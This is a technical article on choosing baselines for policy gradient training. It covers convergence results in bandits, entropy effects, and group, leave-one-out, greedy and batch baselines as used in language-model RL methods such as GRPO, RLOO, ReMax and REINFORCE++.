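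Chung and colleagues trained a policy on a three-armed bandit 15 times with each of four baselines, using one sample per step. The policy started out choosing the worst arm 88% of the time, the middle arm (reward 0.7) 12% and the best arm 0.6%. With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs settled on the middle arm. With a baseline 1/2 lower, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs again settled on the middle arm. With a baseline 1/2 above the minimum-variance one, every run reached the best arm, though some took longer. Every run also reached the best arm when the baseline was the policy's expected reward.

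For natural policy gradient on this problem, the minimum-variance baseline weights each reward by $1/\pi(a)$ and starts at about 0.98. The lower baseline is initially 0.48, so drawing the 0.7 arm makes that arm more likely. The upper baseline is initially 1.48, which is above every reward, so drawing any arm makes that arm less likely.

The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps. An agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, where nearby goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest gave a reward of 1. Over 50 runs per baseline, policies trained with lower baselines became deterministic sooner, and with a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance one, the agent ended up reaching no goal. Agents trained with higher baselines received more reward, but their policies stayed too random to become fully optimal.

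### How a run gets stuck for good

A two-armed version shows why such a failure can be permanent. The arms give rewards of 1 and 0, and $p$ is the probability of drawing the better one. With a baseline of −1, natural policy gradient changes $\theta$ by $+2\alpha/p$ after the better arm and $-\alpha/(1-p)$ after the worse one. The average change is $+\alpha$ at every value of $p$, so the policy improves in expectation. Yet Chung and colleagues found that 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs converged to the worse arm at three increasing step sizes.

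Each draw of the worse arm lowers $\theta$ by at least $\alpha$, so a run of such draws makes $p$ shrink exponentially. The probability that the run never ends is the infinite product of $1-p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the better arm after $t$ draws of the worse one. Because $p_t$ shrinks exponentially, this product is greater than zero. From $p = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.5, the policy has about a 24% chance of never drawing the better arm.

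Chung and colleagues then asked how far a baseline can be from $b^*$ before this happens. If the baseline is $b = b^* + \epsilon$, with $b^* = 1-p$ as before, the natural gradient estimate is $1 - \epsilon/p$ after the better arm and $1 + \epsilon/(1-p)$ after the worse one. When $\epsilon$ is below −1, drawing the worse arm always makes it more likely, and a run can keep drawing it forever. When $\epsilon$ is between −1 and 0, drawing the worse arm makes it less likely once its probability is close enough to 1. They proved that the policy converges to the better arm in this range, and also for $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. When $\epsilon$ is 1 or more, drawing the better arm always makes it less likely, and they could prove only that $\theta$ eventually passes any given level, which does not mean it stays there.

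### Why the minimum-variance baseline can fail

With two arms, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline converges to the best arm. Chung and colleagues proved that this can fail with three arms. On the bandit with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, the algorithm has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal arm with the minimum-variance baseline, but it converges to the best arm with probability 1 with a different baseline that has higher variance.

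The proof depends on whether the baseline is above or below the second-best reward. Suppose the policy draws the middle arm 99% of the time and each of the others 0.5%. The weights $1/\pi(a)$ are about 1 for the middle arm and 200 for each of the others, so the minimum-variance baseline is close to the average of the other two arms' rewards, 1 and 0, which is 0.5. The middle arm's reward of 0.7 exceeds this by 0.2, so drawing it makes it still more likely. The other two arms remain equally likely, so the baseline stays near 0.5 and the next draw has almost the same effect. At the experiment's step size of 0.025, the policy has about a 13% chance of never drawing another arm.

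Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1, which Chung and colleagues call a gap baseline, avoids this failure. Drawing the best arm makes it more likely, and drawing either of the others makes that arm less likely, which also raises the best arm's probability. Every sample therefore moves the policy in the right direction, even though step sizes vary more. Choosing a gap baseline requires knowing roughly the rewards of the best and second-best arms, so it is more useful for explaining the failure than for preventing it in practice.

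They also proved that natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline if a separate sampling policy keeps every action likely enough and importance ratios correct the updates.

### How the value baseline makes updates less aggressive

Using the policy's expected reward $V$ as the baseline does not require knowing this gap in advance. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Mei, Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best action with probability 1. The expected shortfall from the best reward falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. When all rewards are positive, the same algorithm without a baseline has a nonzero probability of failing to converge to the best action.

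Variance cannot explain the difference. A rare action contributes $r(a)^2/\pi(a)$ to the expected squared update without a baseline and $(r(a)-V)^2/\pi(a)$ with one, and both terms grow without limit as $\pi(a)$ approaches zero. Mei, Chung and colleagues instead attribute the success to less aggressive updates, meaning that the policy approaches certainty more slowly when it keeps drawing the same action.

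Return to the policy that draws the middle arm 99% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.698, so the middle arm's advantage is only 0.002, a hundredth of what it was with the minimum-variance baseline. In general, let $q = 1-\pi(a)$ be the total probability of all actions other than $a$. Then

$$r(a) - V = \sum_{a' \neq a} \pi(a')\,\big(r(a) - r(a')\big) \le q$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The closer the policy is to certainty, the less it gains from drawing the same action again.

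If each draw of an action raises its parameter by a constant amount, then $q$, the probability of drawing any other action, falls exponentially with repeated draws. The sum of $q$ over all future steps is then finite, so there is a positive probability that the policy never draws another action. With the value baseline, the increase is proportional to $q$. In continuous time, $q$ then falls at a rate proportional to $q^2$, which gives $q \approx 1/(kt)$ for some constant $k$. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so the policy is certain to draw another action eventually.

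When the policy draws the best arm, that arm's advantage is 0.302, and dividing by its probability of 0.005 makes the step large. With a step size of 0.025, the arm's probability rises from 0.5% to 2.2%. The expected reward rises to 0.703, so the middle arm now has a negative advantage and loses probability each time the policy draws it.

Even when convergence is guaranteed, it can be very slow. In a simulation by Mei, Chung and colleagues with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy initially gave 88% probability to an action worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97. It took about 8 million updates to move away from the worse action. Their theory also assumes that the baseline is the true expected reward, which an average over a group of eight responses estimates only roughly. For noisy rewards, the theory requires step sizes that depend on the true reward of each action.

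### Ordinary gradients are more forgiving

Language-model developers generally use ordinary policy gradients, for which these permanent failures are less of a concern. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the ordinary method converges to the best action without a baseline if the step size is constant and sufficiently small and no two actions have the same average reward. The factor $1-\pi(a)$ in the ordinary update slows learning as the policy nears certainty, much as the value baseline slows the natural update. A baseline that narrows the range of the rewards still improves the constants in the result.

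*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence proof to any constant step size, but in its simulation convergence could be very slow when the step size was large. On a bandit with four actions, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. At a step size of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best reward after a million updates, and at 1,000, three in ten were.

A higher baseline isn't always better, either. Mei, Zhong and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient on ten actions, with the best one starting at a probability of 2% or 3%. A baseline equal to the average of all past rewards did worse than no baseline. A mediocre action dominated the early samples, so the baseline settled near that action's reward. When the policy then drew the best action, the update was scaled by the small difference between the two rewards instead of the full reward. A low baseline avoids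 this problem in the first table, where a rare correct answer produced an update of +0.99.

### From bandits to language models

Bandit theory gives each action its own parameter and usually assumes one sample per update. None of these proofs covers language models, which share parameters across all prompts and responses. Language model training also averages each update over many responses. Subtracting a common baseline $b$ changes the batch update by $-b$ times the average score, which shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples. With 256 prompts and eight responses each, a batch has 2,048 responses, making this term about 45 times smaller than with a single response.

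A 0-or-1 checker also avoids the trap in the three-armed bandit, which requires an intermediate reward that can exceed a low baseline. In any group with both correct and wrong answers, the average reward lies strictly between 0 and 1, so correct answers always get a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage. Partial credit and reward-model scores can provide the intermediate reward that makes the trap possible.

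Language models clearly share the bandits' tendency to become more deterministic. Researchers track this with entropy, $H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$, usually averaged over the tokens a model writes. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that many policy gradient algorithms reduce entropy during training, which leaves the model less able to explore.

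Part of this loss happens with any baseline. Suppose a model has two correct methods, which it uses 30% and 10% of the time, and answers wrongly the rest of the time. Both methods have the same advantage, 0.6, but the expected ordinary update to each method's parameter is also proportional to that method's probability. As Mei, Zhong and colleagues point out for tied actions, the more common method therefore increases its lead. With a step size of 1, the ratio between the two methods' probabilities rises from 3.0 to about 3.4 in one step. A baseline that leaves the expected update unchanged cannot prevent this on average.

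For a single sampled token $y$, *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the change in entropy is, to first order, the advantage times a quantity that does not depend on the advantage. For a softmax with one parameter per token, this works out as

$$\Delta H \approx \alpha A\left[\sum_v \pi(v)^2\big(\log\pi(v)+H\big) - \pi(y)\big(\log\pi(y)+H\big)\right]$$

The bracket is usually negative for a likely token and positive for an unlikely one, so reinforcing a likely token tends to lower entropy and penalizing it tends to raise it. But the bracket averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy, for the same reason that the score does. Subtracting a constant from every advantage therefore changes the entropy effect of individual samples but not the expected first-order effect.

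The sign of the advantage nevertheless makes a large difference in practice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages caused the most severe loss of entropy among the methods compared, while training only on those with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high. With a 0-or-1 reward and a fixed baseline $b$ between 0 and 1, correct answers contribute $(1-b)\nabla_\theta J$ to the expected update for a prompt and wrong answers contribute $b\,\nabla_\theta J$, so both push the model in the same direction. The difference must come from something else, such as random variation in finite samples, clipping, or the weight each choice gives to easy and hard prompts.

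Hao and colleagues compared their length-weighted baseline with GRPO, drawing fresh samples for every update, so clipping played no part. Entropy and diversity stayed similar under the two methods. The researchers measured diversity by how much the responses to a problem overlapped in wording, with lower scores meaning more diversity. The length-weighted method scored 66.8 on MATH-500 and 63.2 on the 2025 AIME, and GRPO scored 66.7 and 63.9. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which could mask a small effect of the baseline, but a large effect seems unlikely.

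More entropy does not reliably mean better performance either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the published findings as conflicting. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, two methods left the model with entropies of 0.017 and 0.187 but nearly the same average accuracy on in-distribution tests, 45.5% and 45.7%.

### Quantile baselines

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to control entropy through the baseline. It replaces the group average with a quantile, the lowest reward in the group such that at least a fraction $K$ of the responses score no higher. With rewards of 0 and 1, the baseline is 0 if the group's success rate is at most $1-K$, and 1 otherwise.

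With $K = 0.4$, the switch happens at a success rate of 60%. On harder prompts, correct answers get a positive advantage and wrong ones get zero, while on easier prompts, correct answers get zero and wrong ones get a negative advantage. About 80% of responses get zero advantage, so the model learns from the rare successes on hard prompts and the remaining failures on easy ones.

$K$ affected training as the bandit results would suggest. At $K = 0.2$, most prompts had a baseline of 0, and training was stable, with low entropy and limited gains in accuracy. At $K = 0.8$, most prompts had a baseline of 1. Entropy rose, responses grew longer, and accuracy was volatile and stopped improving early. Wu and colleagues suggest 0.4 when entropy is too high and 0.6 when it is too low.

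They added the quantile baseline to four existing training methods, each of which limits changes to the policy in a different way. The table gives percent accuracy on the 2024 AIME for single attempts and for 16 attempts per problem, where a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

| Training method | One attempt, average | One attempt, quantile | 16 attempts, average | 16 attempts, quantile |
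|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher, 8B model | 39.7 | 48.2 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Clip-Cov, 8B model | 42.4 | 46.0 | 68.6 | 73.2 |
| KL-Cov, 8B model | 44.9 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| GSPO, 30B model | 43.8 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 71.7 |

The gains on single attempts were smaller on the 2025 AIME, between 0.1 and 4.4 percentage points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences between methods are less certain than the consistent direction of the results.

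The explanation is also less certain than the effect. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that a higher baseline increases entropy after one step, but it treats the expected change in an output's parameter as proportional to $\pi(y)(r(y)-b)$. The exact expected gradient of a softmax policy has a second term, which cancels the baseline:

$$\pi(y)\big(r(y)-b\big) - \pi(y)\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-b\big) = \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

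The proof therefore does not show that a higher baseline raises entropy under unbiased, unclipped policy gradient. The quantile is also not strictly a valid baseline, because its calculation includes the reward of the response being scored.

Clipping plausibly explains part of this. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the lower and upper limits on the importance ratio move entropy in opposite directions, even when rewards are random. Wu and colleagues tested the two halves of their method separately and found that the upper limit also affected which half mattered more. Ignoring wrong answers on hard prompts gave nearly the full benefit when the limit was 1.28, but ignoring correct answers on easy prompts mattered more when it was 1.20.

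## Choosing a baseline for each prompt

A training batch contains hundreds of prompts, and a baseline that works well for one may work poorly for another. The expected reward for each prompt is a natural choice, but developers can only estimate it, and their methods differ in accuracy and in how much extra computation they need.

### One constant for all prompts

Suppose a checker gives rewards of 1 and 0, the success rate on a prompt is $p$, and the baseline is a constant $c$. The average squared advantage is then

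$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-c)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-c)^2$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and the baseline is $b$, the mean squared advantage is $p(1-p) + (b-p)^2$. The noise in the update is nearly proportional to this quantity if the length of the score vector (the gradient of the answer's log-probability) is unrelated to the reward. The first term comes from the randomness of the model's answers, and the second is the noise added when the baseline differs from $p$. The best constant baseline for a mixed batch is the average success rate, and the second term then averages out to the variance of $p$ across prompts.

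If the model solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, the best constant baseline is 0.5 and the average squared advantage is 0.25. With a separate baseline for each prompt it would be 0.09, so the constant baseline requires nearly three times as many samples for the same precision. It also makes the advantage five times as large as it should be for nine samples in ten, since correct answers on the easy prompts get 0.5 instead of 0.1 and wrong answers on the hard ones get −0.5 instead of −0.1.

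Reward models make the problem worse because the arbitrary zero point of their scale can differ between prompts. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 in one small batch during the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After a full pass through the data, the range was still −8.1 to 7.6.

### Running averages and batch averages

The baseline that takes the least computation is the average of all rewards received so far in training, which requires no extra responses and almost no memory. However, it is the same for every prompt, and it lags behind the model's current average reward when the model is improving.

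Averaging rewards over the current batch gives a baseline that does not lag behind the policy. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The average includes the response's own reward with a weight of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of responses in the batch, so subtracting it multiplies the expected update by $(N-1)/N$. With a typical batch of 1,024 responses, this makes the expected update about 0.1% smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another bias, which also shrinks as the batch grows.

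Sampling one response per prompt lets a batch cover as many prompts as possible. Hu and colleagues recommend this for general chat training, where they value variety. For harder tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, they recommend a second version of REINFORCE++ that samples several responses per prompt. It subtracts each group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the batch.

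### The reward of the greedy answer

A language model can also answer a prompt greedily, by choosing the most likely token at every step instead of sampling. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) introduced the greedy answer's reward as a baseline. Training then makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the model would produce with greedy decoding at test time.

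Li and colleagues applied the idea to large language models with ReMax. For each prompt, the model generates one sampled response and one greedy response, and the advantage is the sampled response's reward minus the greedy response's reward. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the current parameters, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased.

The greedy reward estimates the reward for the model's most likely choices, not its average reward. With a 0-or-1 checker, the baseline is always 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is wrong, correct samples get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones get 0; if it is right, correct samples get 0 and wrong ones get −1. This works well when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, but at a success rate of $p = 0.5$, the average squared advantage is twice what it would be with the true success rate as the baseline.

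Li and colleagues proved that, for a choice between two answers with positive rewards, the greedy baseline gives lower variance than no baseline if the better answer has a probability of at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the greedy baseline can raise the variance, and so can using the average reward as the baseline.

ReMax generates two responses per prompt but has no critic to train. In the ReMax paper's tests, responses were at most 512 tokens long, and generating one took less time than a training step. A pass through 33,000 samples on four GPUs took 1.8 hours with ReMax and 2.9 hours with PPO, partly because PPO had to move some of its data out of GPU memory to fit. The extra response requires more computation for reasoning models, whose answers are much longer, and ReMax does not train on it.

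### A stored estimate for each prompt

Single-stream methods generate one response per prompt at each step and compare its reward with an estimate stored from earlier visits to the same prompt. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and Ding (2026) as an example of training with a single response per prompt to save computation.

A simple version of such an estimate is a running average $v$ for each prompt, which the algorithm updates after each new reward:

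$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(r - v)$$

If the success rate stays constant, the variance of $v$ settles at $\eta/(2-\eta)$ times the variance of the reward. With $\eta = 1/4$ that is one seventh, so $v$ is as precise as an average of seven fresh samples, without having to generate them. The baseline is valid as long as the algorithm computes the new response's advantage before updating $v$.

The estimate lags because the model changes between visits. If the model's success rate on a prompt rises by 0.05 from each visit to the next, an estimate with $\eta = 1/4$ ends up 0.2 too low. At $p = 0.5$, the square of this error is 0.04, slightly larger than the variance of 0.036 from randomness in the stored rewards. A larger $\eta$ shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier. The method also needs repeated visits, so it helps little when training passes through a large set of prompts only once or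 twice.

### Other responses to the same prompt

If the model generates several responses to each prompt, the rewards of the others can serve as a baseline for each one. The leave-one-out baseline for response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The responses are independent, so the estimate is unbiased. Kool, van Hoof and Welling popularized this method, which later researchers call REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019). They trained a model to plan short tours through 20 cities and compared the method with a batch average and a greedy baseline. The model reached the same performance with less training data when they sampled several tours for each set of cities.

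*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credits the idea to Mnih and Rezende (2016), and *ARMS* (2021) also cites 2014 work by Salimans and Knowles. The 2020 paper extends the idea to groups of samples without duplicates, which give more information when a model is nearly certain of its answer. These samples are not independent, so the estimator needs additional weights to stay unbiased.

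Many implementations subtract the average of the whole group, $\bar r$, instead. This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response it is subtracted from, but the consequence is mild. Since the other rewards sum to $G\bar r - r_i$,

$$r_i - b_i = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The group-mean baseline gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out gradient, because every advantage in the group differs by that same factor. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two correct ones, each with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The group mean is 0.25, so correct responses have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25. The leave-one-out baseline is the mean reward of the other seven responses. It is 1/7 for a correct response, which gives an advantage of $6/7 \approx 0.857$, and 2/7 for a wrong one, which gives $-2/7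 \approx -0.286$. Both advantages are 8/7 times their group-mean values.

Han and Hu point out that the learning rate can absorb this factor, so the two baselines are equivalent in practice. That holds only if every group has the same size. If some prompts get two responses and others sixteen, subtracting the group mean multiplies their gradients by 0.5 and 0.94, which gives the smaller groups less weight.

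The following table compares the average squared advantage for several baselines on prompts of different difficulty. We assume that the greedy answer is right when $p = 0.9$ and wrong when $p = 0.1$.

| Baseline | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Constant of 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Reward of the greedy answer | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
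| Reward of one other sample | 0.180 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| Average of seven other samples | 0.103 | 0.286 | 0.103 |

The reward of a single other sample is a poor baseline because it is as random as the reward it is subtracted from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) makes this point about models that revise an answer after a critique. Subtracting the reward of the model's own first attempt adds the full variance of that reward, whereas subtracting the average reward of $N$ first attempts adds only $1/N$ of it. The choice also affects what the model learns. If the first attempt was already correct, a correct revision has zero advantage when that attempt is the baseline, but a positive advantage when the average is the baseline, unless all $N$ first attempts were correct.

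*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) compared the greedy and leave-one-out baselines on image captioning, using five sampled captions per image for both. The leave-one-out baseline gave lower gradient variance throughout training and improved CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, by 0.8 to 3.0 points on four model architectures. In five repeated runs of one model, CIDEr improved every time, by an average of 0.6 points. The leave-one-out baseline was also slightly faster because it does not need a greedy caption. When Luo replaced the greedy caption with a single extra sample, CIDEr fell from 122.7 to 122.1, which is consistent with the table.

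### Group relative policy optimization

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 in its paper on DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics, and made it widely known in 2025 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO combines a group baseline with two other components. It first centers and scales the rewards in a group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, usually with a small constant added to avoid division by zero. GRPO uses $A_i$ as the advantage of every token in response $i$ and applies PPO's clipped objective, so it can take several steps on the same samples. The original version also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model.

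In the group with two correct answers out of eight, $s$ is about 0.433, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by $s$ changes how much weight each prompt gets because $s$, unlike the factor $(G-1)/G$, varies from one group to another. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, is the same as the leave-one-out method up to a constant factor.

GRPO's main attraction is that it does not need a critic. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, notes that a critic must be trained and that its errors pass into the policy's updates. When a program can check the answers and the model already makes many attempts per prompt, their average reward provides a baseline with almost no extra computation.

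### What estimating the average costs

The average of a small group is noisy, and this noise enters the gradient. For independent samples from the current policy, we can calculate its effect exactly. Let $V$ be the true expected reward for the prompt, $g$ the true gradient, and $\psi_i$ the score of response $i$. Replacing $V$ with the leave-one-out baseline changes the gradient estimate by

$$-\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \psi_i\,(r_j - V)$$

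This term averages zero, because each product combines two independent quantities that both average zero. It is also uncorrelated with the estimate that uses $V$, so its variance simply adds. When we square the sum, a product of two terms has a nonzero average only if both involve the same pair of responses. Each term multiplied by itself contributes $\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2$, and each multiplied by its mirror image, with $i$ and $j$ swapped, contributes $\lVert g\rVert^2$. There are $G(G-1)$ terms, so the variance of the leave-one-out estimate is

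$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{G} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2}{G(G-1)}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of a one-sample estimate with $V$ as the baseline. The second term is the price of not knowing $V$, and it shrinks roughly as $1/G^2$.

If the length of the score is unrelated to the reward and the gradient is small compared with the noise, $\sigma_V^2$ is close to $\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2$. The total variance is then about $\sigma_V^2/(G-1)$, so a group of eight with a leave-one-out baseline is about as precise as seven samples with the true average reward as the baseline. Estimating the average doubles the variance at $G = 2$, but adds 14% at $G = 8$ and 1.6% at $G = 64$.

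An average over the whole batch is less noisy than a group average but ignores differences between prompts. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) notes that pooling rewards across a batch can substantially lower the variance when prompts have similar rewards. The shrinkage in the title refers to a statistical method that pulls noisy group averages toward the overall average. If the variance of true success rates across prompts is $\tau^2$ and the typical variance of rewards on one prompt is $\sigma_r^2$, the most accurate mixture gives the leave-one-out average a weight of

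$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_r^2/(G-1)}$$

and the rest to the batch average. For groups of eight and success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, $w$ is 0.93, so the group average is nearly sufficient. If the success rates are 0.4 and 0.6, $w$ is only 0.23, and the batch average alone would be a better baseline than the group average.

### The gradient as an average over pairs

Zhou and colleagues analyzed the same estimator as a U-statistic, an average of some function over all pairs (or larger subsets) of a sample. They showed that with a leave-one-out baseline, the gradient estimate for a prompt is the average of

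$$\tfrac12\,(\psi_i - \psi_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

over all pairs of responses. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A pair with one correct and one wrong answer makes the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, 12 of the 28 pairs contribute. This is the usual sample estimate of a covariance, which is what the policy gradient is.

We can use U-statistics to split the estimate into the true gradient, the error that would remain even if the true value function $V$ were known, and a remainder. The last two are uncorrelated, and the expected squared remainder shrinks as $1/G^2$, as in the exact formula above. For large groups, the estimator therefore becomes as accurate as one that uses $V$, which Zhou and colleagues call the oracle property.

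They also prove that no other baseline that depends only on the prompt can do better for large $G$. This result assumes that, for each prompt, the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward, which makes the average reward the best baseline. Zhou and colleagues justify the assumption by the success of algorithms that use the value function as a baseline, but this is only indirect evidence. The assumption may well fail if correct and wrong answers differ in length. The oracle property would still hold, but matching the true average would no longer minimize the variance. They treat importance ratios, the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for moving away from the reference model in a supplement, not in their main analysis.

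They measured the gradient estimate's error on 500 arithmetic questions, using three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and group sizes $G$ from 4 to 64. REINFORCE without a baseline had the largest error in every case. At $G = 8$, the leave-one-out estimate was already close to the one that used the true value function, and at 32 and 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

### Choosing the group size

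A larger group gives a more accurate gradient for each prompt, but with a fixed number of responses per step it leaves room for fewer prompts. If $N$ is the total number of responses, the batch contains $N/G$ prompts, and Zhou and colleagues find that the expected squared error of the gradient is at most about

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ measures the noise that remains with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ measures the noise from estimating the baseline. The best group size is $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. It does not depend on the budget $N$, so a developer with twice the budget should use twice as many prompts, not larger groups. With the exact $G(G-1)$ in place of $G^2$, the best group size is one larger.

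The error changes little near the best group size, so a developer need not find that size precisely. Suppose the best size is 32 and $c_2$ is about equal to $c_3$, as the approximation above suggests. Under the exact formula, a group size of 16 or 64 then increases the error by less than 2%. Smaller groups increase it more, by 8% at a size of 8 and about 26% at a size of 4.

Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with 1,024 responses per step. They tried six group sizes from 4 to 128 and repeated each run five times. A size of 32 gave the best average accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most differences between sizes were not statistically significant, as expected with such a flat minimum.

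They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition math problems, with budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 responses per step. The best group size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest, although the theory predicts that it should not change. They suspect that the limited number of training prompts caused the shift. It could also be chance, because they ran each setting only once and the best accuracies were all between 77.6% and 78.2%. At the smallest budget, groups of 8 scored lower than groups of 4 (74.9% against 76.8%), which is hard to explain except by variation between runs.

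These calculations assume that every response takes the same amount of compute and matters only for its effect on the noise. They don't account for, for example, the fact that a larger group is less likely to have all correct or all wrong answers.

### Comparisons in training

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) helped persuade developers that preference training does not need PPO. They trained Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion) to summarize posts or to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses with reference responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response.

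| Method | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline for each token | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The leave-one-out method beat the running average in every column, but it also used two or four times as many responses per prompt, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference. Going from two responses to four raised the average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%. PPO's poor results may be partly due to its settings. Its Llama dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for the leave-one-out method.

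Ahmadian and colleagues argued that noise matters less in training language models than in other uses of reinforcement learning. A pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so destructive updates are less likely than in training from scratch.

A later comparison by Hu and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each of four baselines, using the same reward model and 20,000 varied prompts, and scored the results on Chat-Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests.

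| Method | Baseline | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | Batch average | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | Group average | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | Greedy answer | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |

The batch average should be the noisiest of these baselines when rewards vary widely between prompts, yet it tied for the best score with a quarter as many responses per prompt as GRPO. REINFORCE++ also divides advantages by the batch's standard deviation and GRPO divides them by the group's, while the other two methods do neither. GRPO and RLOO use equivalent baselines, so the 2.2-point gap between them must come from something else, such as the scaling or chance. No gap in the table is larger, so it is difficult to attribute any of the differences to the baseline.

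Hu and colleagues found similarly mixed results on mathematics, where the rewards were 0 or 1 and both methods sampled several responses per prompt. After training on MATH problems, the model trained with batch averages scored 21.0% on the 2024 AIME and the one trained with GRPO scored 19.0%. On MATH-500, GRPO scored 73.0% and batch averages scored 72.0%. On logic puzzles, batch averages had a mean score of 62.1 against 55.7 for GRPO, and the gap appeared on the harder puzzles. These runs also changed both the baseline and the scaling.

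Hu and colleagues used the version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts group averages to train a model that writes Python code to solve mathematics problems over several steps. It reached an average accuracy of 24.1% on competition problems, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The two critic-free methods, REINFORCE++ and GRPO, used the same group baseline, so the baseline cannot explain the gap between them. Hu and colleagues report that subtracting the group average makes training with tools more stable, because many attempts fail outright. If every attempt at a prompt fails, all of them have an advantage of zero before batch normalization, instead of the negative advantage that a batch average would give them.

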